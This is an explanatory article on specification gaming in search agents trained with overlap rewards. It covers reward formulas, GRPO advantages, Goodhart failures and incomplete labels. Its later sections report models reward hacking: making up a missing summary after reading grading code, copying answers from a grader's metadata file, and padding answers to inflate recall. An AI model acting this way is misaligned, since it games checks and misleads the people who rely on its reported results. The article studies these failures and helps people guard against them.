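# Specification gaming when search agents are rewarded for overlap with ground truth

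## What does an overlap reward measure?

A search agent is a language model that uses a search engine to answer questions. It writes a query, reads the passages returned, searches again if needed, and then answers. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question many times, a program gives each attempt a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely.

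An overlap reward scores a search agent for matching the reference text in a question-answering dataset. These datasets hold a reference answer for each question, often with accepted variants, and some also hold gold passages, which annotators marked as evidence. Matching the agent's output against this text is the easiest way to compute a reward.

The person who asked the question wants a correct answer that the retrieved evidence supports, that covers everything they asked and that they can use as it stands. If the evidence isn't there, they want the agent to say so. *Deep Research* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of autonomous research agents, describes a similar aim for report-writing agents, which is to produce comprehensive and faithful reports grounded in evidence from the web. An overlap reward is a proxy for this goal, something developers can measure and reward in its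 place.

A well-known failure of proxy rewards is specification gaming, also called reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of the paper's examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In another, a boat-racing agent earned extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks instead of finishing the race. Neither case requires an intent to cheat, because the learning algorithm worked as it should and the fault was in the reward. A search agent rewarded for useful finds along the way is more like the boat, and one rewarded only for its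 final answer is more like the robot arm.

Most of the published evidence on search agents concerns small open models answering questions from Wikipedia, so results that sound general may not apply to other models or tasks.

### The loop, and what training does to it

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the system that much later work copies or uses as a baseline. Its prompt tells the model to reason first, then either search or answer. When the model finishes a query, the surrounding software pauses it, sends the query to the search engine, adds the top three passages to the running text between two markers, and lets the model continue. When the model finishes an answer, the attempt ends. If it writes neither, the software inserts a stock sentence telling it to rethink. The default limit is four actions. A rollout is one complete attempt, from first query to final answer,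 and the policy is the agent's current way of acting, which training changes.

In one transcript from Jin and colleagues, the loop works as intended. The question asks in what city and state the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious was born. A model with the same kind of training but no search engine guessed Beyoncé and answered "Houston". The search agent looked up the fragrance and found Britney Spears, then looked up her birthplace and found McComb, Mississippi. It ran a third search, on McComb, before answering. Jin and colleagues interpret that last search as self-verification, which may be right, but the reward would have been the same without it.

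The models came from the open Qwen2.5 family and had 3 or 7 billion parameters (14 billion in an appendix). The training questions came from two standard datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the searchable text was a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Training was outcome-only, with a reward of 1 if the final answer equalled the reference answer and 0 if it didn't. The model received no separate reward for its queries, the passages it retrieved or tidy formatting. *ReSearch* (2025), a system from the same month, also uses reinforcement learning without supervised examples of reasoning steps.

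Outcome-only training teaches a model to search, at least when searching makes its answers match. As training went on, the 7-billion-parameter model called the search engine more often, although the reward never mentioned searches. Its average score over seven datasets reached 0.431, compared with 0.304 for retrieving once and then answering, with no training, and 0.276 for reinforcement learning without a search engine. Jin and colleagues used exact match both as the reward and to evaluate the model, so these scores measure gains in matching the reference answers. Correctness very likely improved too, since a model would rarely produce "McComb, Mississippi" by accident, but the scores don't measure how much it improved or whether the passages supported the answers.

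A rollout mixes text the model wrote with text the search engine returned. Jin and colleagues exclude the returned text from the update, which trains the model only on the text it wrote. Otherwise the algorithm would also train it to produce Wikipedia passages. Without this exclusion, the average score fell from 0.431 to 0.343.

### Scoring rollouts against one another

The reward doesn't act on the policy directly. The algorithm first converts it into an advantage, which expresses how much better or worse a rollout did than expected. Jin and colleagues mostly used an older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which a second network learns to predict the expected reward. Many search agents use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) applied to mathematical reasoning. GRPO needs no second network. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same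 question, with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and takes the group itself as the standard of comparison:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token that the model wrote in rollout $i$ then gets the same advantage $A_i$, queries included. The update maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

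where $\rho_i$ is the probability of the rollout under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clipping removes any benefit from pushing that ratio too far in one step, and the last term penalises drift from a reference model. Group sizes vary a lot: 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a well-known reasoning model, and 5 in the GRPO runs of *Search-R1*.

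Suppose the question is "Which river flows through the capital of Slovakia?" and the reference answer is "Danube". Of five rollouts, two answer "Danube", two answer "It is the Danube river", and one answers "Vltava", which flows through Prague. An exact-match reward scores them 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.4 and the sample standard deviation is about 0.55, so the two short answers get an advantage of +1.10 and the other three get −0.73. The algorithm penalizes the correct sentence as much as the wrong river. It also makes every query in those three rollouts less likely, however good the queries were.

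So what GRPO reinforces is whatever separates high scorers from low scorers within a group. Sometimes that is better searching. Here it's brevity.

When all the rollouts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal for that question. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem. Five rollouts may all fail on a hard question even though one found half the evidence and the others found none. Outcome-only training ignores that difference, which is the main reason to reward retrieval as well as answers.

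### Four comparisons under one name

"Overlap with ground truth" can refer to several pairs of texts, and the scores that result can disagree completely about a single rollout.

The Slovak question might have two gold passages, one stating that Bratislava is the capital of Slovakia and the other that the Danube flows through Bratislava. An agent might retrieve three passages: the gold passage about the capital, a passage on Budapest that mentions the Danube, and an irrelevant one. It then answers "It is the Danube river".

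**Retrieved passages with gold passages.** This is the classic comparison of information retrieval. If $D_k$ is the set of the top $k$ retrieved documents and $D^*$ the set of gold ones, then

$$\text{recall@}k=\frac{|D_k\cap D^*|}{|D^*|},\qquad \text{precision@}k=\frac{|D_k\cap D^*|}{|D_k|}$$

The agent found one of the two gold passages, so recall at 3 is 1/2 and precision at 3 is 1/3. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) also accounts for order. It discounts each returned document's relevance by the logarithm of its rank, adds up the discounted values, and divides the sum by the total for a perfect ranking.

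An agent that searches several times has no single ranked list, so its developers count over everything it has retrieved so far. The share of the required gold evidence that has turned up is the evidence coverage, here also 1/2. Huang and colleagues define it over subquestions. If $V$ is the set of subquestions and $c_v$ is 1 once the agent has retrieved all the passages that subquestion $v$ requires, and 0 until then, coverage is

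$$\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}c_v$$

A subquestion that needs two passages earns nothing for just one of them. The result also depends on which documents are counted. *Harness-1* (2026), a search agent whose reward credits both finding and selecting evidence, reports recall separately for the documents the agent selected and for all the documents it encountered. An agent can have high recall over the documents it encountered but low recall over those it selected if it finds relevant documents and then discards them.

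**Retrieved passages with the reference answer.** Gold passages are expensive to annotate, and many datasets lack them. Answer containment does without. Writing $R$ for the retrieved passages and $A^*$ for the accepted reference answers,

$$\text{containment}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if some } a\in A^* \text{ occurs as a string in some } d\in R\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the example, containment is 1 entirely because of the Budapest passage, which does not mention Slovakia. Huang and colleagues, who test this type of reward under the name "answer match", note that the answer string can occur in an unrelated passage. This will happen more often with shorter and more common answers, and for answers such as "yes" or "1990", containment provides very little information.

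**The answer with the reference answer.** These are the scores that outcome-only training usually rewards. They work on normalised text, typically lower-cased and without punctuation or articles. For an answer $y$, with $\mathrm{n}(\cdot)$ for normalisation,

$$\text{EM}=\max_{a\in A^*}\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{n}(y)=\mathrm{n}(a)],\qquad \text{cover EM}=\max_{a\in A^*}\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{n}(a)\text{ occurs in }\mathrm{n}(y)]$$

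Exact match (EM) demands equality, while cover exact match is satisfied if the reference answer turns up anywhere inside the agent's answer. Token F1 gives partial credit. It treats both texts as unordered bags of words and takes the harmonic mean of precision $P$ (the share of the answer's words that the reference also has) and recall $R_w$ (the share of the reference's words that the answer also has):

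$$F_1=\frac{2PR_w}{P+R_w}$$

When a question has several accepted answers, the highest F1 counts. Removing the article from "It is the Danube river" leaves four words, one of which matches the accepted answer, so $P=1/4$, $R_w=1$ and $F_1=0.4$. Other possible answers to the same question score as follows.

| Answer | Exact match | Cover exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danube | 1 | 1 | 1 |
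| The Danube. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It is the Danube river | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| It is not the Danube | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Vltava | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I could not find enough evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A correct sentence and its denial get the same value on all three scores, because the scores depend only on which words are present. An honest admission that the evidence is lacking scores no higher than the name of a wrong river. Under GRPO, the correct sentence still gets a negative advantage even with partial credit. If token F1 replaces exact match for the five rollouts above, the short answers get an advantage of +1.01, "It is the Danube river" gets −0.37, and "Vltava" gets −1.29.

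*SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension dataset of more than 100,000 questions, used exact match and token F1 as its evaluation metrics. Every answer was a stretch of text from a given passage, yet people scored only 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1 against other people's answers. Most mismatches came from one person including a phrase that another left out, as in "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". This noise is tolerable for ranking systems on average, since it affects all of them, but it's riskier in a reward because the model can learn the annotators' habits of phrasing along with the facts.

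Comparing the answer with the retrieved passages requires no reference text. It concerns grounding, which is the answer's dependence on the evidence. A crude version would count how many of the answer's words occur in the passages. The Danube answer would pass that test because the word appears in the Budapest passage, even though no retrieved passage places the Danube in Bratislava. The answer presumably came from the model's training or from a guess based on nearby places. String matching is poor at judging whether a passage implies the answer, so developers who want to reward grounding usually need another model. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists a few systems that try to reward it. One of them, R-Search, has a separate model answer from the evidence and scores that answer against the reference with F1. This score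 measures whether the evidence is good enough for another model to answer from, but not whether the agent used it.

In another variant, *PROGRESS* (2026) compares the agent's queries with queries that a teacher model wrote for the same question, so the "ground truth" is itself machine output. A report of higher overlap or recall is hard to interpret without knowing which two texts were compared. The single rollout on the Slovak question could correctly be scored 0, 0.4, 1/2 or 1, depending on that choice.

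### Why developers reward overlap anyway

Researchers use string matching partly because of cost. Jin and colleagues trained for 500 steps with batches of 512, which meant grading at least 256,000 answers for one model. String matching can do this for almost nothing, and anyone can reproduce the grades. Human grading is impractical at this scale, and using a large language model as the grader would make every run substantially more expensive.

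The other common justification is the fear of reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* used fixed rules to reward its model on reasoning tasks. It avoided neural reward models (networks trained to predict how good an output is) because they had proved susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training and took a lot of resources to retrain. Jin and colleagues cite the same precedent. The argument is a good one for mathematics, where the model gives a number that is either right or wrong. It applies less well to questions that people answer from documents, where a fixed rule can also have many weaknesses for the policy to discover, as the Danube table shows.

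Retrieval rewards have the added advantage of being dense, meaning they give feedback during a rollout as well as at its end. A program can check for gold passages after every search, and can distinguish between failed rollouts that an outcome reward would score the same. Huang and colleagues add evidence coverage to the outcome reward for this reason. The survey by Lin and colleagues lists many other intermediate signals, including bonuses for new information and penalties for redundant searches, but a match between the final answer and the reference is still by far the most common component.

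Rewarding a searcher for recall is older than search agents. In *Task-Oriented Query Reformulation with Reinforcement Learning*, Nogueira and Cho (2017) trained a small neural network to rewrite queries. It picked words from the original query and the documents that query returned, sent the new query to the search engine, and received recall at 40 as its reward. The network treated the search engine as a black box and learned only from the results. On questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, recall at 40 rose from 23.4% with the unmodified query to 33.7% with the best trained version. It rose from 43.6% to 47.9% on a Wikipedia task and from 12.9% to 15.1% on academic papers. Precision also improved slightly. Nogueira and Cho said they chose recall as the reward because it improved their other metrics too.

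Nobody had judged the documents in their ground truth to be relevant. For the Wikipedia task, the query was an article's title joined to a section heading, and the relevant documents were the paragraphs of that section. For the academic task, the query was a paper's title, and the relevant documents were the papers it cited. For *Jeopardy!*, the one relevant document was the Wikipedia article whose title was the answer. These are sensible ways to get hundreds of thousands of training examples without human labelling, but the labels are proxies for relevance even before any agent starts to optimise for them.

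Later systems such as DeepRetrieval apply the same idea to large language models. Nogueira and Cho's system was meant to produce a list of documents, so rewarding recall came close to rewarding the task. But search agent users mostly read the answer, and a recall reward covers only one of the steps toward producing it.

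## Why can the score rise while answers get no better?

Rewarding retrieval makes sense only if better retrieval leads to better answers. That depends on four assumptions, any of which can fail: passages that match the labels contain the evidence, an agent that has the evidence uses it, an answer that uses the evidence is correct, and a correct answer helps the user.

A passage can match the label but lack the evidence, even when there is no labelling mistake. Under Nogueira and Cho's *Jeopardy!* labels, for example, a river's article would count as a hit for a clue about a battle fought on its banks, even if the article never mentioned the battle.

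An agent can also find the evidence and ignore it. On the Slovak question, it might retrieve both gold passages and still answer "Danube" from memory, as it would have without searching. This does harm only when the agent's memory is wrong, because it then gives a wrong answer despite having retrieved the right evidence.

An agent can use the evidence and still answer incorrectly. For example, an agent asked which of two bridges is older might find their opening dates, 1890 and 1909, and then name the bridge from 1909.

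A correct answer can still leave out information the user needs. Suppose a user asks whether they can take two medicines together. The reference answer is "yes" and the agent answers "yes", but neither mentions the dose above which the combination is dangerous.

A retrieval reward would miss all four failures. Exact match checks a point near the end of the chain, so it would catch the mistake about the bridges but not the answer from memory or the missing dose. Even if each of the four steps works nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones did, only about 66% of the rollouts that match the labels end in a helpful answer.

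### Hackable rewards

Training can also strengthen one step while weakening another. Suppose a search agent finds the evidence for 70% of questions and turns it into a helpful answer 80% of the time, so 56% of its answers are both supported and helpful. A second policy runs many more queries and fills its context with passages. It finds the evidence for 90% of questions, but the extra passages make the evidence harder to use, so it turns that evidence into a helpful answer only 60% of the time, which gives 54%. The second policy's retrieval score is 20 points higher, but its share of supported, helpful answers is 2 points lower.

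Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy with this property hackable. Writing $J$ for the expected reward of a policy, a proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)<J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi)>J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

In the example, 0.7 is less than 0.9 and 0.56 is more than 0.54.

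*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe because no choice of rooms can score higher than another while being worse for the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. As a rule of thumb, a designer can leave things out if, combined, they matter less than any single thing that stays in. Retrieval rewards fit this rule poorly because they leave out the answer.

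Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent may use any policy, including randomized ones, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. Under that condition, no useful proxy is both simpler than the true reward and unhackable.

The simplest version of the proof assumes that a pair of rewards is unhackable and that neither is constant. It mixes two policies, one that is best on both rewards and one that is worst on both, by tossing a weighted coin before each rollout to decide which to follow. With the right weight, this mixture can match any other policy's score on either reward. If matching some policy required different weights for the two rewards, a mixture with a weight in between would beat that policy on one reward and lose to it on the other, making the pair hackable. The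 two weights must therefore always be equal, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

An overlap reward is therefore hackable almost automatically, and a developer learns very little from calling it hackable. Skalse and colleagues note that their definition requires only that a harmful change of policy exist, and training may never find it. They also consider the definition arguably too strict, because it counts policies that are excellent for the user but score badly on the proxy, and training is unlikely to reach those policies.

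### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind the law, which often occur together.

The regressional kind comes from noise. If the proxy is the goal plus random error, selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. On yes-or-no questions, half of all blind guesses might match the reference answer, so some of the rollouts that training reinforces are guesses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out how much this costs. When the goal $X$ and the noise $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, the expected true gain is the proxy gain multiplied by

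$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the quality does, half of the improvement in the score is real. This kind of noise exaggerates progress, but it can't make the answers worse.

The score can rise without better answers because of extremal failure, in which the relationship between proxy and goal holds over the range the designers observed but breaks down outside it. Going from three retrieved passages to ten probably improves both coverage and answers. An agent that has learned to retrieve two hundred will have excellent coverage but may be unable to find the relevant sentence.

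Causal failure happens when the proxy and the goal are correlated for a reason that changing the proxy doesn't affect. Easy questions tend to have both high coverage and correct answers, so the two will be correlated across a dataset even if finding more gold passages does little to help answer any particular question. A developer who assumes that high coverage causes the correct answers will overestimate how much rewarding coverage can improve them.

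In the adversarial kind, another agent with its own goals exploits the metric. A website owner who wanted traffic from search agents could fill pages with names and dates that are likely to be answers. Answer containment would then be 1 for pages that explain nothing. Manheim and Garrabrant also place the "cobra effect" here. The name comes from a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the payment. Training a search agent on overlap is fairly similar, with the developer offering the reward, but a policy can learn to exploit the reward without having any goal of its own.

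Optimisation can stop helping or start to do harm, depending on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these cases weak and strong respectively. They prove that long-tailed discrepancies between measure and goal, where very large errors are not so rare, favour the strong case.

Before search agents became common, *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2023) described three ways in which learned rewards give high scores to bad text: accidental correlations due to noisy labels, correlations that occur naturally in the data, and a shift away from the kind of text the reward was trained on. In all three cases, reinforcement learning can amplify the bad pattern even when the reward looks accurate on its training data.

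### Correlated at the start

Developers choose proxies because high scores and good results go together in the behaviour they have seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy.

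One of Laidlaw and colleagues' test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds do mean shorter commutes. But when the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 to about −57,000. Human drivers almost never park on an on-ramp, so the correlation seen in ordinary driving did not reflect the effect of blocking one.

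A search agent's base policy, the language model before training, sends a few sensible queries, and its answers are more often right when those queries retrieve the gold passages. Coverage of the gold passages is therefore a good proxy for answer quality before training. After several hundred training steps, the agent may search in ways the original model rarely did, and the earlier correlation is then no evidence of whether higher coverage still goes with better answers.

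Laidlaw and colleagues also derive a guarantee. Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be the improvements over the base policy, each measured in standard deviations under that policy. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

where $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy in the situations it reaches and the actions it takes there. With $r=0.6$ and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the true reward is certain to have improved only while $\chi^2$ is below about 1.56. Beyond that it may still have improved, but the formula no longer guarantees it.

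The penalty in GRPO's objective instead compares the probabilities of the model's own tokens, so it applies to actions rather than to the situations they lead to. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, this distinction disappears. For an agent that acts many times, it can matter a lot, because small changes in each action can add up to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin dosing, penalties on actions alone gave a true reward no better than the base policy's, while the best penalty on situations and actions together cut the shortfall by about a third. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the same distinction to matter for language models that use tools. A search agent is an obvious candidate because a slightly different query can bring back entirely different passages.

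This definition is strict. *Search-R1* almost certainly doesn't meet it, because its answers very likely improved over those of the untrained model. An agent whose score rises 20 points while its answers stay the same doesn't meet it either, although its developers would have good reason to be unhappy.

### Over-optimisation curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how far a developer can push a proxy before the goal suffers, using the kind of reward model that is trained on human comparisons of answers. Human judgements at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained much smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against the small reward models and tracked the gold score. The small models' scores kept rising, while the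 gold score rose for a while and then fell.

If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

which peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The constants depend on the proxy. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the peak came later and was higher. The size of the policy made surprisingly little difference: models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. Gao and colleagues put most of the decline down to extremal failure, because optimisation moved the answers away from those on which the proxy had been trained.

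Later work has mostly confirmed the curve for learned reward models and explained part of it. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that in a simple model the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M,K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. This explains why the gain at first rises with the square root of the divergence. It also means that extra data improves the gain very little. In their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the peak gain closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, which grows by only 40% as $M$ increases 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000. They selected among sampled answers and didn't train a policy, so this part of the evidence concerns the proxy more than the training algorithm.

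Retraining the reward model on fresh data between rounds also helps. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports less over-optimisation with each round, though the improvement levelled off after three.

The true reward doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. This proxy gives every answer the wrong score but still ranks them all correctly, so picking the answer with the highest score does no harm. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which, depending on the conditions, the true reward may improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline first and then recover.

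Unlike all of these, overlap rewards aren't trained. String matching doesn't become less accurate on unfamiliar text the way a network does, and $M$ has no obvious counterpart. The curves are therefore a reason to expect trouble, but their formulas shouldn't be applied to search agents.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer comparison. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request by citing the features of the request that mattered. The program was simple enough to analyse completely, so they could compute exactly which features those were. The true reward combined precision and recall over the cited features, with small deductions for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. They trained the model on various degraded rewards and also scored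 every rollout with the true reward.

One degraded reward counted recall and ignored precision, much like a reward for evidence coverage. After 150 steps, this reward reached 0.974 on held-out cases, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.692. The model was padding its explanations, citing an average of 7.4 features, up from 6.1 early in training. The drop in true reward is small relative to the measurement uncertainty. The missed improvement is much clearer, since the same model averaged a true reward of 0.871 when trained on it directly. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software, the recall reward was also the more damaging of two rewards that encouraged padding.

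In the same experiment, a reward for the right decision alone reached its maximum almost at once, so the rollouts tied and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Another reward, based on an outdated copy of the program with one rule missing, gave scores that were far too low but ranked explanations nearly correctly, and the model learned about as well as with the true reward. However, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that errors can slow training even when they preserve the order of policies.

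The damage can be much larger. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained with GRPO on legal questions lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 held-out examples while its proxy reward rose. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. Accuracy was already falling early in training, from 0.50 at step 15 to 0.33 at step 45, so there was no long period of real improvement in which a developer could have stopped training.

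### How a rare trick spreads

Take a group of five rollouts for the same question. Four are honest attempts that score 0.5 each, and one uses a trick that scores 1.0 without giving a better answer. The mean is 0.6 and the population standard deviation is 0.2. The honest rollouts get an advantage of $(0.5-0.6)/0.2=-0.5$ and the gamed one gets $(1.0-0.6)/0.2=+2$. (With the sample standard deviation, as in the Danube example, the figures are −0.45 and +1.79.)

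The size of the bonus does not affect this advantage. If the gamed rollout had scored 0.51, its advantage would still be +2, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. In general, one gamed rollout among $G$ gets an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$ when the others tie, which is almost +4 in a group of 16 and almost +8 in a group of 64. A trick that adds a hundredth of a point can therefore dominate the update for a question on which the honest attempts all score the same.

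As the trick becomes more common, the pressure shifts from rewarding it to punishing whatever honest rollouts remain.

| Gamed rollouts out of five | Advantage of a gamed rollout | Advantage of an honest rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 | +1.22 | −0.82 |
| 3 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| 4 | +0.50 | −2.00 |
| 5 | 0 | (none left) |

Once all five rollouts use the trick, the reward gives the policy no push back towards honest attempts.

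The trick has to occur at least once before training can reinforce it, but it can be rare. If each rollout has a 1% chance of producing it, it will appear in about 5% of groups of five rollouts, 15% of groups of 16 and 47% of groups of 64. Over the 256,000 or more answers in a training run like that of Jin and colleagues, even a trick with a one-in-ten-thousand chance per answer should occur about 26 times.

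The discussion so far concerns a single question, but the same weights produce the answers to every question, so what the model learns on one affects the others. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this in a deliberately tiny setting, with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters, 64 multiplication problems, and a grader that accepted the right answer and one designated wrong answer to each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer and kept the number of grading errors constant. They measured the hack fraction, the probability that a rewarded answer is wrong.

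When each problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced the hack fraction from about 0.13 to 0.03. When the grader accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, GRPO with groups of eight raised the hack fraction by 0.66. Training switched from lowering the hack fraction to raising it when about 27% of the problems shared the error. Training on a problem makes the wrong answer more likely if the grader accepts it there and less likely if the grader rejects it. Li and colleagues confirmed that sharing was responsible by giving each problem its own copy of the network, after which the number of problems that shared the error made almost no difference.

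Training can therefore quickly spread a trick that the model seldom uses but that earns reward when it does. It tends to suppress a trick that seldom earns reward, although Li and colleagues found that at high learning rates even a wrong answer accepted on a single problem could be amplified. If the experiment's results carry over to search agents, a stray error in one question's labels is a fairly minor worry. Retrieving far more passages than necessary is a bigger one, because it raises recall on almost any question. However, the experiment was very different from training a language model with a search engine, and the researchers planted the wrong answers themselves.

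### How often models game specifications

Two benchmarks from 2026 measured specification gaming in widely used models. Neither tested retrieval, so they don't show how often search agents game specifications.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. In one, the model had to summarise a set of articles, but one article's file was empty, and the grader checked only that every summary existed and had the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading code and made up the missing summary. Every model they tested gamed the score at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so the most and the Claude models the least.

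They also compared four open models with versions given further reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later version gamed more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, possibly because much of the training used mathematics and coding problems. Some of the earlier models were also too weak to carry out the more complicated exploits.

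*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with files and code that could be solved honestly or through shortcuts, such as copying answers from a metadata file that the grader used. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and pretraining as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, whereas DeepSeek-V3's later training relied mainly on supervised examples. Because the two models differ in all their training after pretraining, the comparison can't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause, but the difference is in the same direction as in the four pairs.

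The models in both benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. Some heavily trained models rarely gamed the tasks, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to lead to frequent gaming. But Thaman found that models with gaming rates near zero on the standard tasks exploited shortcuts more often on harder versions, where an honest solution took more work.

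## What happens when the ground truth is incomplete or wrong?

The failures described so far can occur even with perfect labels, but real labels also contain mistakes. Annotators miss relevant passages, so an agent earns no reward for finding them. Programs that label passages by searching for the answer string wrongly accept passages that contain it but don't help answer the question.

Suppose the collection behind the Slovak question also holds a passage on river cruises, which answers the whole question by mentioning that the Danube flows through the Slovak capital. The annotators never saw this passage and marked two others as gold. Four of five rollouts find one gold passage each, and the fifth finds only the cruise passage. Under evidence coverage, the first four score 1/2 and the fifth scores 0, so the fifth gets an advantage of −2 and the others +0.5. Training then makes the fifth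 search less likely, even though it was the only one to find the full answer.

Answer containment would credit the cruise passage, but also the irrelevant one on Budapest.

### Relevant passages without labels

Missing labels are very common. MS MARCO, a large collection of questions from the Bing search engine, is a standard training set for retrieval systems. For each question, its builders showed an assessor ten passages, and the assessor picked one that contained an answer. The assessor didn't have to find every passage with an answer among the 8.8 million in the collection, or even the best one. *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues, 2021) reports that 94% of the 6,980 development questions have only one labelled passage.

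They then ran a neural ranking system on these questions. For 5,112 of them, it ranked a passage other than the labelled one first. Crowdworkers compared the two passages and preferred the system's choice 2,996 times, or 59% of the time. The labelled passages were probably relevant too, but a system that always ranked them first would get a perfect score and give people a worse result for many questions. Arabzadeh and colleagues also quote the developers of another retriever, RocketQA, who checked top-ranked unlabelled passages by hand and judged 70% of them relevant.

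Questions that need several documents have a similar problem. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) describes how crowdworkers write such a question from a chain of documents and mark the supporting paragraphs. The gold passages are therefore the ones the question writer used, and an agent that reaches the answer through other passages may score nothing.

A missing gold document is weaker evidence of a failed search when the retriever is stronger. In *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) ran four retrievers of increasing strength on 858 conversation turns and had language models judge whether the top five documents supported the reference answer. When none of the five was a gold document, the models judged that they supported the answer anyway in 28% of cases for the weakest retriever and 72% for the strongest. In one case, a user asked why glucose meters don't pick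 up other sugars, and the retriever returned a document explaining that the meter's enzyme is specific to glucose. The dataset listed that document as irrelevant.

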